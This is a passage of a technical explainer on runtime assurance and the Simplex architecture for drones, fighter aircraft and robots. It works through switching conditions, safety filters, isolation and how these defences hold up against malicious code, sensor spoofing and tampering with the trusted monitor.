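# Runtime assurance as a defence against corrupted code and unverified commands in autonomous systems

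## What is runtime assurance, and what tampering is it meant to withstand?

Runtime assurance is a way to keep a machine safe while it is run by a controller that has not been fully verified. A small trusted component checks the controller's output during operation and overrides it when it would put the machine in danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the field, describes forms of the method, often under other names, that protect road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms. Engineers devised it to guard against faults such as programming errors, flawed designs and pilots losing consciousness. Whether it also withstands deliberate tampering depends a good deal on where the tampering happens.

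### A drone and its fence

A delivery drone, for example, might have to stay inside a geofence, a mapped boundary it may not cross. The software that steers it plans routes, avoids power lines, saves battery and perhaps uses a neural network to interpret camera images. This software is the primary controller, the capable but unverified part that normally runs the system. A human with a remote control could also be the primary controller.

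The monitor sits between the primary controller and the motors, and passes or rejects each command based on the drone's position and velocity. If it rejects a command, a backup controller takes over. The backup is a much simpler program that may be able to do only one thing, such as brake and hover. What the drone does after the backup takes over, such as hover, land or stop, is called its fallback. Engineers call the standard arrangement of a primary controller, a backup controller and a switch between them the Simplex architecture. Some newer designs, called safety filters, have no switch. They alter an unsafe control signal as little as possible and leave the primary controller in charge.

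The safety rule is an inequality, φ(x) ≥ 0, where x is the drone's state (its position and velocity) and φ(x) is its distance from the fence, positive on the inside and negative on the outside. The safe set contains every state that satisfies this inequality. If there are several rules, the state has to satisfy all of their inequalities. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other, where φ is the distance between them minus 30.

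It isn't enough for the drone to be in the safe set. Suppose it is one metre inside the fence and flying straight at it at 15 metres per second. It has broken no rule yet, but if its hardest braking is 5 metres per second squared, it needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, and no controller can save it. The states from which the backup controller can still keep the drone inside the safe set, now and for all later time, make up the recoverable set. This set is usually smaller than the safe set, and its shape depends on what the backup controller does and on how strong the motors are. The monitor has to step in before the drone leaves the recoverable set, which may be well before it gets anywhere near the fence. (Readers who turn to the tutorial should know that Hobbs and colleagues use "constraint set" for what is here the safe set, and "safe set" for what is here the recoverable set.)

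### Why not verify the controller beforehand?

Runtime assurance would be unnecessary if engineers could prove before the first flight that the primary controller never does anything dangerous. They can sometimes prove this for a simple controller, but it is very hard for a complex one. In commercial aviation, the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure is a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or about one failure in a billion hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for some 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so flight testing alone cannot show that a controller meets the threshold. Engineers must also analyse the design, which gets harder as the design grows.

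Learned controllers make verification harder. Training sets the numbers that determine their behaviour, so an inspector has no line of code to check against a requirement. Researchers have built and verified some neural network controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity and changeability of these systems often rule out rigorous guarantees. Each software update also puts the old proof in doubt. With runtime assurance, the proof covers only the monitor and the backup controller, so it gets no harder as the primary controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it when the primary controller changes. The tutorial cautions that runtime assurance should raise confidence in a system but does not remove the need for some initial confidence in the primary controller.

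Machines had unverifiable parts long before they used neural networks. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, yet the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. His other example is an airliner whose autopilot is certified to Level A, the highest level, but takes its commands from a flight guidance system so complex that it reaches only Level C. Engineers had solved such problems one at a time, and Sha wanted a general pattern.

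Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, named the pattern in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under him, describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha gives the example of a team that has formally verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. The fast program runs first, in its own compartment, and can rearrange the items but not add, delete or change them. A small verified routine then checks that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct and usually fast.

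A checker can verify that a list is in order, but it often cannot verify that a steering command is the right one. Sha's architecture therefore applies a weaker test. The monitor rejects any command that might carry the machine out of the region where the simple controller can keep it stable. Any other command gets what Sha calls "the benefit of doubt". His best-known real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the envelope where the older laws could take over.

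The Simplex architecture was first meant to let engineers safely upgrade feedback control and radar systems while these were running, even if the new software or hardware contained faults, according to Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They describe a factory line manager who refused a process improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant. The technician who wrote the control code had left the company, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production at a cost of thousands of dollars. The usual protection at the time was to run identical software on several computers and take the majority output. This guards against a broken computer but not against a design error, because every copy contains it. It also hinders upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the vote cancels any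 improvement, and if they upgrade the majority, one bug can bring the system down. Sha and colleagues instead proposed pairing controllers that could behave quite differently as long as both met the same requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. A factory could then try new software on a running process and return to the old software if the new one misbehaved.

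*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's own, also gives a budgetary reason to keep the backup simple. In the usual model, the probability that a program with failure rate λ runs for a time t without failing is R(t) = e^(−λt). If a team divides a fixed budget among several full versions of the same software, it can put less effort into each, and each version's λ rises. A backup that only has to meet the safety requirements takes little enough work that the team can get it right.

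### Auto GCAS

The best evidence that runtime assurance works outside the laboratory comes from fighter aircraft, where the untrusted controller is the pilot. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third shout, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, took control. It rolled the wings level, pulled up, and ended the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

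According to Edwards AFB, the Californian air base where much of the flight testing took place, the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile generated from onboard elevation data. As soon as the two touch, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is safe. As in the drone example, the comparison is the monitor and the roll-and-pull manoeuvre is the backup controller. The system responds the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or fixated on a target, because all three produce the same trajectory.

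A system like this could easily annoy its pilots into switching it off. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighter units, requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Every unnecessary takeover reduces availability, the machine's ability to go on doing its job, and the loss is serious if a fighter pulls up in the middle of a low-level attack. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that a US Navy squadron flew 16 flights over flat desert and mountains to make sure that a related system for older F/A-18s did not activate falsely. The Navy expected to begin fielding that system in 2026.

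Auto GCAS has saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft, according to *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, an undated article by Castrejon from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system. Lockheed Martin, also a developer, gives the same figures on its page *Auto GCAS* and specifies that all 12 aircraft were F-16s. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) adds three F-22s, based on incidents that the Air Force Safety Center had disclosed, while Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reported that Lockheed Martin officially credited the system with saving one F-22 pilot. The firm official count is therefore 12 aircraft, and 15 is plausible. Neither count is recent, and U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance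 system* (2026) gives no newer total, though it reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system on its F-16s in May 2026.

A human pilot can also serve as the backup. At the Air Force's Test Pilot School, Castrejon writes, two test aircraft use experimental autonomy software as the primary controller, within limits tighter than the aircraft can withstand. If the software exceeds those limits, a human pilot takes over. Hobbs, the tutorial's lead author, told Castrejon that she hoped to add geofencing, which would keep the software from flying the aircraft outside a set area.

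### From faults to attackers

All of these systems guard against accidents, such as a pilot losing consciousness or a bug in a factory controller, rather than against an opponent. Much of safety engineering relies on the unstated assumption that faults are not timed to do harm. If a bug makes the drone lurch toward its fence at full power at random moments, it will mostly do so in the middle of the field, where the drone has room to brake. An attacker who could cause the same lurch would wait until the drone was near the fence, at top speed, with the wind behind it. An attacker can also obtain a copy of the drone, study how the monitor works, and look for whatever it leaves unchecked. A figure like 10⁻⁹ per flight hour then loses most of its meaning, because it describes how often a combination of circumstances arises by chance, and an attacker can arrange those circumstances deliberately.

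Tampering can enter a system like the drone's at four places:

1. The primary controller's code. An attacker hides malicious instructions in a software update or in a component from an outside supplier, or alters the learned model itself.
2. The command link. The drone's software is intact, but orders reach it from someone who has no right to give them, or from a legitimate operator whose account or ground station an attacker controls.
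3. The sensors. The attacker feeds the drone false measurements, for example counterfeit satellite signals that put it 200 metres from where it really is. This is sensor spoofing.
4. The trusted base, meaning all the hardware and software that must be correct and untampered for the safety guarantee to hold. It includes the monitor, the backup controller and the switch, the processor and operating system they depend on, and the stored coordinates of the fence.

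The original design covers tampering with the primary controller's code, even though it was built for accidents. Hobbs and colleagues define an assured mechanism as one that keeps the system safe for all time regardless of the primary controller. Sha makes the same claim for his sorting example, which is provably correct for every possible sorting component, including a human who sorts the list by hand. These guarantees do not assume that the primary controller is usually right or that it fails at random, so they apply to a controller full of malicious code as they do to any other unverified controller.

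Even here, the monitor enforces only the rules that someone has written down. If the drone's safe set requires only that it stay inside the fence, a corrupted primary controller can make it hover over a playground, film through windows or drain its battery, and the monitor will pass every command.

The worst-case guarantee also has conditions, which Sha lists. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component or the software that connects the two. The simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault in the "fault model", the designers' list of what can go wrong. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024), a NASA paper on drones, models the Simplex architecture in a theorem prover and treats the primary controller as a black box that might do anything. It still assumes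 that the monitor samples often enough to leave time for a correction and that the backup controller is trustworthy. Engineers worried about faults can reasonably establish these conditions at design time, but an attacker can try to break any of them.

The design therefore assumes that nobody tampers with the trusted base. Sha's condition about corruption concerns faults that spread from complex software by accident. Containing code written to break out would require strong isolation between the untrusted software and the trusted parts. Auto GCAS shows how much a design can relax its protections when there is no adversary. Lockheed Martin notes that the pilot can override it, so the pilot, who is the untrusted controller in this design, can overrule the monitor. That is sensible with a human in the cockpit, and an unconscious pilot will not use the override. On a drone, corrupted software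 with access to the same override could switch the protection off.

The assumption about sensors is just as explicit. Sha and colleagues wrote in 1995 that they assumed the states of the plant (the physical system under control) were observable, meaning that the controllers can find out where the machine is and what it is doing. If the measurements are false, a monitor can apply its rule correctly and still let the machine crash. Auto GCAS, for example, relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, and with a false position it would compare the flight path with the wrong piece of ground.

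Runtime assurance protects only partly against forged orders sent over the command link. If a forged order tells the drone to fly across the fence, the monitor blocks the resulting motor command, because its check does not depend on where the order came from. But the Simplex architecture does not verify who sent an order, and the monitor does not stop a harmful order that breaks none of the written rules. An order addressed to the trusted base itself is more dangerous still, because it can move the fence or disable the monitor.

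## How does a monitor know when to overrule the controller?

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller before the drone leaves the recoverable set, but switching too readily makes the primary controller pointless. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) repeats an observation by Bak and colleagues that a safe switching rule is easy to design, since the system can use the backup controller all the time. The hard part is keeping the primary controller in charge until just before the backup could no longer save the drone.

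### The switching condition

A state x is recoverable if the drone's state x_b(t), t seconds after the backup controller takes over in x, is in the safe set for every t ≥ 0.

In practice, a monitor works with a set R that engineers have shown to contain only recoverable states. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) requires that R contain no unsafe states and that the backup controller, starting anywhere in R, never take the machine out of it. R may be smaller than the full recoverable set, which leaves the machine just as safe but makes the monitor intervene earlier than it has to.

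It isn't enough to check whether the drone is in R at this moment, because the backup cannot act instantly. Sensors need time to measure, the monitor needs time to compute, and the motors need time to respond. The reaction delay T is the longest that all this can take, and during T the primary controller's dangerous output is still driving the drone. The monitor therefore has to look ahead. Let Reach(x, T) be the set of all states the drone could enter within T seconds of x, whatever commands the primary controller gives within the limits of the motors. The primary controller may keep control only while

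Reach(x, T) ⊆ R.

As soon as Reach(x, T) contains a single state outside R, the backup takes over.

Maderbacher and colleagues use a less cautious version. Their monitor receives the primary controller's next command before the machine carries it out, and computes only the states that command could lead to during one control cycle. If all of them are in R, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command. This works only if every command goes through the monitor and the primary controller cannot replace a command after the check. A monitor that only tracks the machine's motion has to allow for the worst possible command.

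### The geofence in numbers

Suppose the drone is flying straight toward its fence at v = 10 m/s, and an attacker has taken over the primary controller. The worst the attacker can do is accelerate toward the fence at a = 4 m/s². The backup controller brakes at b = 5 m/s², and the reaction delay is T = 0.2 s.

During the delay the drone covers vT + aT²/2 = 2.08 metres and speeds up to v + aT = 10.8 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 10.8² / (2 × 5) = 11.66 metres. The distance the drone needs is therefore

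d = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)² / (2b) ≈ 13.7 m.

The monitor has to hand over when 13.7 metres remain. Without any delay, 10 metres would be enough, so the delay of a fifth of a second adds 3.7 metres. Part of that increase comes from assuming the worst command. If the monitor checked the next command and it only held the speed steady for 0.2 seconds, the monitor could let the drone continue until 12 metres remained.

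If the attacker stretches the delay to one second, for instance by overloading a processor the monitor shares with other software, the same formula gives 10 + 2 + 19.6 = 31.6 metres. The monitor still hands over to the backup 13.7 metres from the fence, because its designers assumed a delay of 0.2 seconds. By the time the brakes engage, the drone has less than two metres left and is travelling at 14 m/s. It overshoots the fence by about 17.9 metres, although the monitor applied its rule correctly and the backup braked as hard as it could.

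The designers could assume a one-second delay, but this would reduce availability. In a field 100 metres wide, a drone crossing at 10 m/s could use 68 metres before the backup stopped it, compared with 86 metres if the designers can guarantee a delay of 0.2 seconds. A guaranteed short delay is therefore valuable even if the system is never attacked.

### Why the proof covers malicious code

The safety proof is a short induction. Suppose the machine is in R at the start of a control cycle. The monitor passes the primary controller's command only if every state the command can lead to is in R. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over, which always keeps the machine in R. Either way, the machine is in R when the next cycle begins. So a machine that starts in R never leaves it, and since R contains no unsafe states, the machine never reaches one.

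This argument does not depend on why the primary controller produced its output, so it covers malware as well as bugs. The proof allows for the worst command in every state, so in this respect an attacker gains nothing by waiting for the worst moment or by having a copy of the monitor's code.

The proof does, however, need several things to be true:

1. The monitor knows the machine's true state. If its position can be wrong by up to 3 metres, designers can add 3 metres to the 13.7. No reasonable margin covers an attacker who can feed the monitor any position at all.
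2. The reaction delay never exceeds T.
3. The model of the machine is correct. In the example, the drone must never accelerate toward the fence faster than 4 m/s² and must always be able to brake at 5 m/s², including in wind.
4. Nobody has tampered with the trusted base.
5. The machine is in a recoverable state when the monitor starts.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) bases a similar proof for self-driving cars on three assumptions. The first is that the check never approves an unsafe action. The second is that there is a set of states, including the starting state, in which the safety layer can always find a safe action that keeps the car in the set. The third is that the safety software is operating within its "validity domain", which is a broad assumption. An earlier design that the paper builds on uses a lidar method that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle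 at distance x only if the obstacle is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The guarantee does not cover lower obstacles, whether they are there by accident or were placed deliberately.

Most forms of runtime assurance rely on the same proof. They differ mainly in how the monitor checks whether a state is recoverable, which determines how much computation the monitor needs and how often it intervenes unnecessarily.

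### Computing the region in advance

Engineers can do most of the computation before the machine runs. They start from a small set of states, compute every state the backup controller could take the machine to from there, and continue until no new states appear. If the resulting set contains no unsafe states, it can serve as R. During operation, the monitor only has to look up whether the predicted next state is in R.

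Tools often certify too few states as recoverable. Computing exactly which states a complex system can reach is, in general, undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case, so practical tools overestimate the reachable states. This is safe, but the overestimate may include an unsafe state that the real machine would never enter, which prevents the tool from certifying some recoverable states.

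R can also be small because the engineers began with few states. Maderbacher and colleagues illustrate this with a toy system whose one variable, x, must stay between −3 and 8. Starting from values between 0 and 1, they certify only the range from −1 to 2. When the primary controller tries to raise x to 4, the monitor runs a new proof before deciding whether to reject the command. The proof shows that the backup could still keep x within its limits, so the monitor extends the range to 4. At x = 6 the proof fails, because the backup's own rules would let x keep rising past 8. A repair program then looks for a short sequence of commands that brings x back into the certified range, finds that two "down" commands are enough, and adds them to the backup. After another repair, the range extends to 8.

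They also tested the method with a simulated racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks. On an ordinary desktop computer, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute, each additional proof took less than a second, and each routine check of whether to switch took about 10 milliseconds. The routine check fits easily within the drone's reaction delay of 0.2 seconds, but a proof that takes most of a second does not, so the backup would have to fly the drone until the proof was finished, which the method allows.

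Engineers can reduce computing time if they accept more interventions by the backup. When each proof covered only a small neighbourhood around the new state, the car needed 2,945 extensions in 15,000 control cycles, and the backup intervened 123 times. With neighbourhoods four times as wide in each dimension, the car needed only 803 extensions, but more of the attempted proofs failed and the backup intervened 268 times.

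Maderbacher and colleagues did not design this method against attackers, and a region that grows during operation raises security questions that a fixed one does not. A malicious primary controller cannot get an unsafe state certified as long as the verifier is sound, but it can choose which states the verifier spends its time on. Repair is riskier because it rewrites the backup controller, and Maderbacher and colleagues suggest copying what the primary controller would do as one way to find a patch. This gives untrusted code a path into the trusted base, so safety depends on the verifier's check of each patch before it is applied. Repair was also slow. Simulating ten laps with it took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore recommend doing repairs in a simulator before deployment, which also removes the path from untrusted code.

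Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, keep all the proofs at design time but make the region less cautious. Their delivery robot must stay within one metre of its planned path. How far it can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so a single region valid for every bend would be very small. They therefore compute a separate region for each range of curvature. While the robot is driving, the monitor uses only the regions for the bends ahead and requires the robot to be in all of them. The robot also has several backup controllers, and the primary controller can continue as long as at least one of them could recover the robot.

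This monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The worst case matters more than the average because the proof requires an upper bound on the delay. Jäger and colleagues also tested how far ahead the monitor has to predict. One control step was enough when the simulated robot behaved exactly like the model. They then used a more realistic simulator to find the horizon needed when the robot was subject to effects missing from the model, and experiments on the physical robot gave a similar figure. To use the larger region, the monitor needs information about upcoming bends, which it estimates from the path. If an attacker can falsify that path, the monitor may use the wrong region.

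### Checking the future while the machine runs

A monitor can also compute, at every step, what would happen if the backup took over, instead of relying on a stored region. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this is often the only practical choice for complex machines, because a region is too hard to compute in advance. It also adapts better to a changing environment, because engineers only need to update the simulation's parameters. But the prediction has to be accurate, and it becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it extends.

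No computer can simulate the backup forever, so the monitor usually simulates it for a limited time and requires that the machine end up in a state known to be safe indefinitely. A drone could be hovering, a car standing at the roadside, and a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, circling. Without this requirement, the monitor would show only that nothing goes wrong before the simulation ends, and the drone could still be one second away from a fence it cannot avoid.

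A single simulation follows only one possible future. If the position is uncertain or the wind may vary, the monitor needs reachability analysis, which computes a set containing all the states the machine could enter. Musau and colleagues used it on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their monitor computes everywhere the car could be over a short horizon, does the same for any opposing car, and switches to a safety controller if the car's set touches an obstacle or the opponent's set. It assumes that the opponent will keep its speed and direction over the horizon. This is reasonable in ordinary racing, but a driver trying to cause a crash could exploit it.

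The main problem with online reachability is computation time. The curved set of reachable states is usually approximated with simple shapes, such as boxes. Each step encloses the true set in a slightly larger shape, and the excess accumulates until the monitor predicts collisions that could not happen. Jäger and colleagues note that tighter methods are usually too slow to run online for nonlinear systems, and that a check that misses its deadline can compromise the safety guarantee.

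Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, solve the deadline problem by always keeping a checked plan in reserve. At each step:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a whole sequence of commands that starts with the primary controller's command and then brings the machine to safety.
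3. The monitor checks the entire sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the machine stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever.
4. If the monitor accepts the sequence, it stores it in place of the old one. If it rejects it, or runs out of time, it keeps the old one.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the monitor removes that command from the list.

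For the drone, a sequence might consist of the primary controller's next command, then three seconds of braking, then hovering. As long as the monitor keeps accepting new sequences, the drone carries out only the first command of each, so the primary controller is flying it. If the monitor rejects a new sequence, the drone carries out the rest of the last accepted one. Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the machine stays safe whatever the primary and backup controllers do, provided it starts with a safe sequence and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one.

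This result is stronger than the usual Simplex guarantee because the backup controller no longer has to be correct. An attacker who corrupts both the primary and backup controllers still cannot cause a collision. The monitor, its stored sequence, its model and its sensor data must still be trustworthy, as must the low-level controller that turns commands such as "accelerate at 1 m/s²" into motor currents. The theorem guarantees only safety. A monitor that rejected every new sequence would satisfy it, and an attacker who controls the primary and backup controllers can force this outcome by proposing only unsafe sequences.

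Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture in two simulations. In one, robots standing in a circle had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The researchers deliberately limited the controllers' computation, so they sometimes produced unsafe plans. In a run with twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units. For seven robots, the checks on a laptop took only about 1.5 milliseconds when allowing for sensor errors and about 2 milliseconds when allowing for disturbances.

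The other simulation involved F-16s flying toward each other across a circle. The backup controller used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had mostly analysed that system for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other, inside the 500-foot limit for a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone were again unsafe, while the monitored aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart and fell into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

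The monitor was also less intrusive than the networks it supervised. In a four-aircraft case that both designs handled safely, the networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet, so they could fly closer to their intended straight lines.

These results hold for the simulated aircraft but may not carry over to real ones. The monitor checked each F-16 sequence with a single simulation, which is enough only if the aircraft behave exactly as the model predicts. With wind or sensor error, it would need reachability analysis on a nonlinear system with 240 variables, and Mehmood and colleagues call such analysis currently intractable for large nonlinear systems. The monitor might also be too slow for live use. The code simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system made a decision every two seconds. If the laptop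 simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions, while crossing the 90,000-foot circle takes nearly two minutes. A checked sequence need not cover the whole crossing, but a live version would probably need faster code or several processors.

A stored sequence also cannot react to events. If a gust pushes the drone sideways, a backup controller that reads the sensors can correct for it, while a fixed list of commands cannot. The monitor therefore has to allow for this drift in advance, and the allowance grows with the length of the sequence.

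### Changing the command with a safety filter

The most common kind of safety filter uses a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is positive inside a recoverable region and zero on its boundary. At each moment the filter chooses the command u closest to the one that the primary controller asked for, subject to

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x).

Here ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h changes under command u, and α is a positive constant that the designer picks. (More general versions replace αh with another increasing function of h.) On the boundary, where h = 0, the inequality requires that h not decrease, so the machine cannot leave. Further inside, h may decrease, but the maximum allowed rate falls as the machine approaches the boundary. h is a control barrier function only if every state in the region has at least one permissible command.

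For the drone, a natural choice is h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the fence. This is the number of metres that would be left over after an emergency stop. If u is the acceleration toward the fence, then d shrinks at rate v, v grows at rate u, and ḣ = −v(1 + u/b). Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With v = 10 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the filter sets these limits:

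| Distance to fence | h | Highest acceleration toward the fence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s², more than the drone can manage |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0, so it may hold its speed |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s², half braking |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s², full braking |

The drone slows down gradually, and the primary controller can still steer it sideways or turn it around. But the filter begins to limit the drone's full acceleration of 4 m/s² at 28 metres, while a switch would not act until 13.7 metres. A larger α makes the filter intervene later. With α = 5, it would not intervene until about 13.6 metres, but it would then brake much more abruptly. None of these figures includes the reaction delay, for which a real filter needs an extra margin.

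If the command enters the machine's equations linearly, finding the closest safe command is an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly and reliably. Otherwise, Jäger and colleagues warn, the problem is harder, and it is difficult to guarantee a maximum computing time. They add that finding a valid h for a nonlinear machine with limited actuators is still an open problem, and that several safety rules can conflict, so that no command satisfies them all. They also note that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off rapidly, which makes the actuators chatter and wears them out. Mehmood and colleagues object that if the optimisation fails at some step, the filter may have no safe command to give, while Black-Box Simplex still has its stored sequence.

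A filter may also be a poor choice once the primary controller is known to be malicious. It leaves that controller in charge of everything except the last correction, so malware can push the drone against the fence for as long as the battery lasts. A switch can be latched so that the backup keeps control until a release condition is met, such as a human inspection.

### The cost of unnecessary interventions

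All these methods sometimes stop a primary controller that was doing nothing dangerous. Bansal and colleagues regard this as a major bottleneck. They build on a design for self-driving cars in which the safety layer could respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping the car completely. In their version, the safety layer first reports the violated constraint to the machine-learning layer and requests a new action. It overrides only if the new action is also unsafe. The safety guarantee still holds because the safety layer checks the second proposal as strictly as the first. But the extra round has to fit into the reaction delay, because malware may never return a new action.

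They also let the safety layer use some machine-learning output, such as the position of lane markings, which designers of such systems normally forbid. They justify this by modelling the probability that a fault in one function spreads to another. Lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent if neither uses the other's results. This is a sensible model for accidental faults, but an attacker who controls the whole machine-learning layer can hide an obstacle and shift the reported lane markings at the same time, so their independence offers little protection.

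### When damage changes the machine

Whichever method the monitor uses, it relies on a model of how the machine moves. Suppose a damaged rotor reduces the drone's braking from 5 to 3 m/s². The distance it needs to stop from 10 m/s rises from 13.7 to 21.5 metres. The recoverable set has shrunk, but the monitor is still using the old one, so it hands over 13.7 metres from the fence and the drone ends up 7.8 metres beyond it. The same thing happens if an attacker alters the motor controllers' software so that they deliver less thrust.

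Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, extend the Simplex architecture to deal with some changes of this kind. They describe the machine by the equation

ẋ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t),

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, u is the command, A and B are known matrices, and f is everything that the model leaves out. While the machine is intact, f is small. Damage makes it larger. An additional monitor compares the machine's actual motion with what Ax + Bu predicts for the command, and so estimates f, apart from its fastest fluctuations. Wang and colleagues prove that this estimate does not depend on which commands the primary controller gives. Faulty or malicious commands therefore cannot mask physical damage, as long as the monitor sees the commands that the actuators actually receive.

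RSimplex hands over to the backup when the estimate of f is larger than an intact machine could produce, or when the state is on the edge of a safety envelope and moving outward. Unlike an ordinary backup, this one subtracts the estimated disturbance from its own command, so that the damaged machine roughly follows the path of an undamaged one. Wang and colleagues calculate the largest possible deviation from that path and shrink the envelope by that amount.

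The monitor detected the physical failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of 5,000 simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion, which used different starting states and failure times. It missed a disturbance that oscillated faster than its filter could follow, but such a failure would still trigger a handover once the aircraft reached the edge of the envelope. In another simulation, the primary controller began to issue random commands after 0.25 seconds. The envelope rule caught this at 0.56 seconds, and the backup then kept the aircraft stable through two physical failures.

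RSimplex works well against many kinds of wear and damage, but its proof does not cover an attack on the actuators. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that sensors and actuators do not fail, and leave such failures to future work. These failures are difficult to cover, probably because the unknown term f in their model depends only on the state and the time, whereas the error caused by a weakened motor also depends on the command. The harder the backup tries to brake, the more thrust is missing. The model also sets no upper limit on the command, so it assumes that the backup can always push hard enough to compensate, which the drone with the damaged rotor cannot do. Finally, the designers must know in advance how large f can become, and there must be a minimum time between one failure and the next. These two assumptions are reasonable for damage but not for sabotage.

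A monitor that simulates the backup online could instead update its model. If it detected that braking had fallen to 3 m/s², it could start handing over at 21.5 metres. This helps only if the drone is still far enough from the fence when the change occurs. A drone flying at 10 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² needs 16.7 metres to stop, even with no delay. If the rotor fails when the drone is 15 metres away, the drone is outside its new recoverable set, and no switching rule can stop it before the fence. The only protection is to assume the weaker braking from the start and accept the larger margin on every flight.

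## What keeps malicious code away from the monitor and the backup?

The safety proof requires that nobody has tampered with the monitor or the backup controller, and that the backup always acts within the reaction delay. An intruder could break both conditions in early Simplex designs. According to *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012), these designs ran the primary controller, the monitor and the backup as application software, so the guarantee held only if the operating system and any other shared software behaved correctly.

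The operating system decides which parts of memory each program may write to and when each program runs, and an intruder with administrator rights can control both. On the drone, that intruder could move the stored fence, replace the monitor with a program that approves every command, or leave everything intact but give the backup no processor time. A programming error in the primary controller is unlikely to do any of these things, so sharing an operating system was an acceptable risk when engineers worried only about faults.

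Isolation protects the monitor and the backup with a barrier that stops a compromised component from reading, changing or delaying them. The barrier can be a separate chip, a thin layer of software beneath the operating system, or a set of limits within the operating system itself. A weaker barrier is usually cheaper, but it works only against an attacker who controls less of the machine.

### A separate chip

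System-Level Simplex, which Stanley Bak and colleagues published in 2009, separates the monitor and the backup from the primary controller. As Mohan and colleagues describe it, the primary controller stays on the main processor, while the monitor and the backup run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The design therefore does not rely on the main processor's operating system to behave correctly. Earlier work on Simplex mainly aimed to make complex systems easier to verify, but Mohan and colleagues used this separation to defend against malware. An intruder with administrator rights on the main processor cannot access the FPGA's internal logic or take away its computing time.

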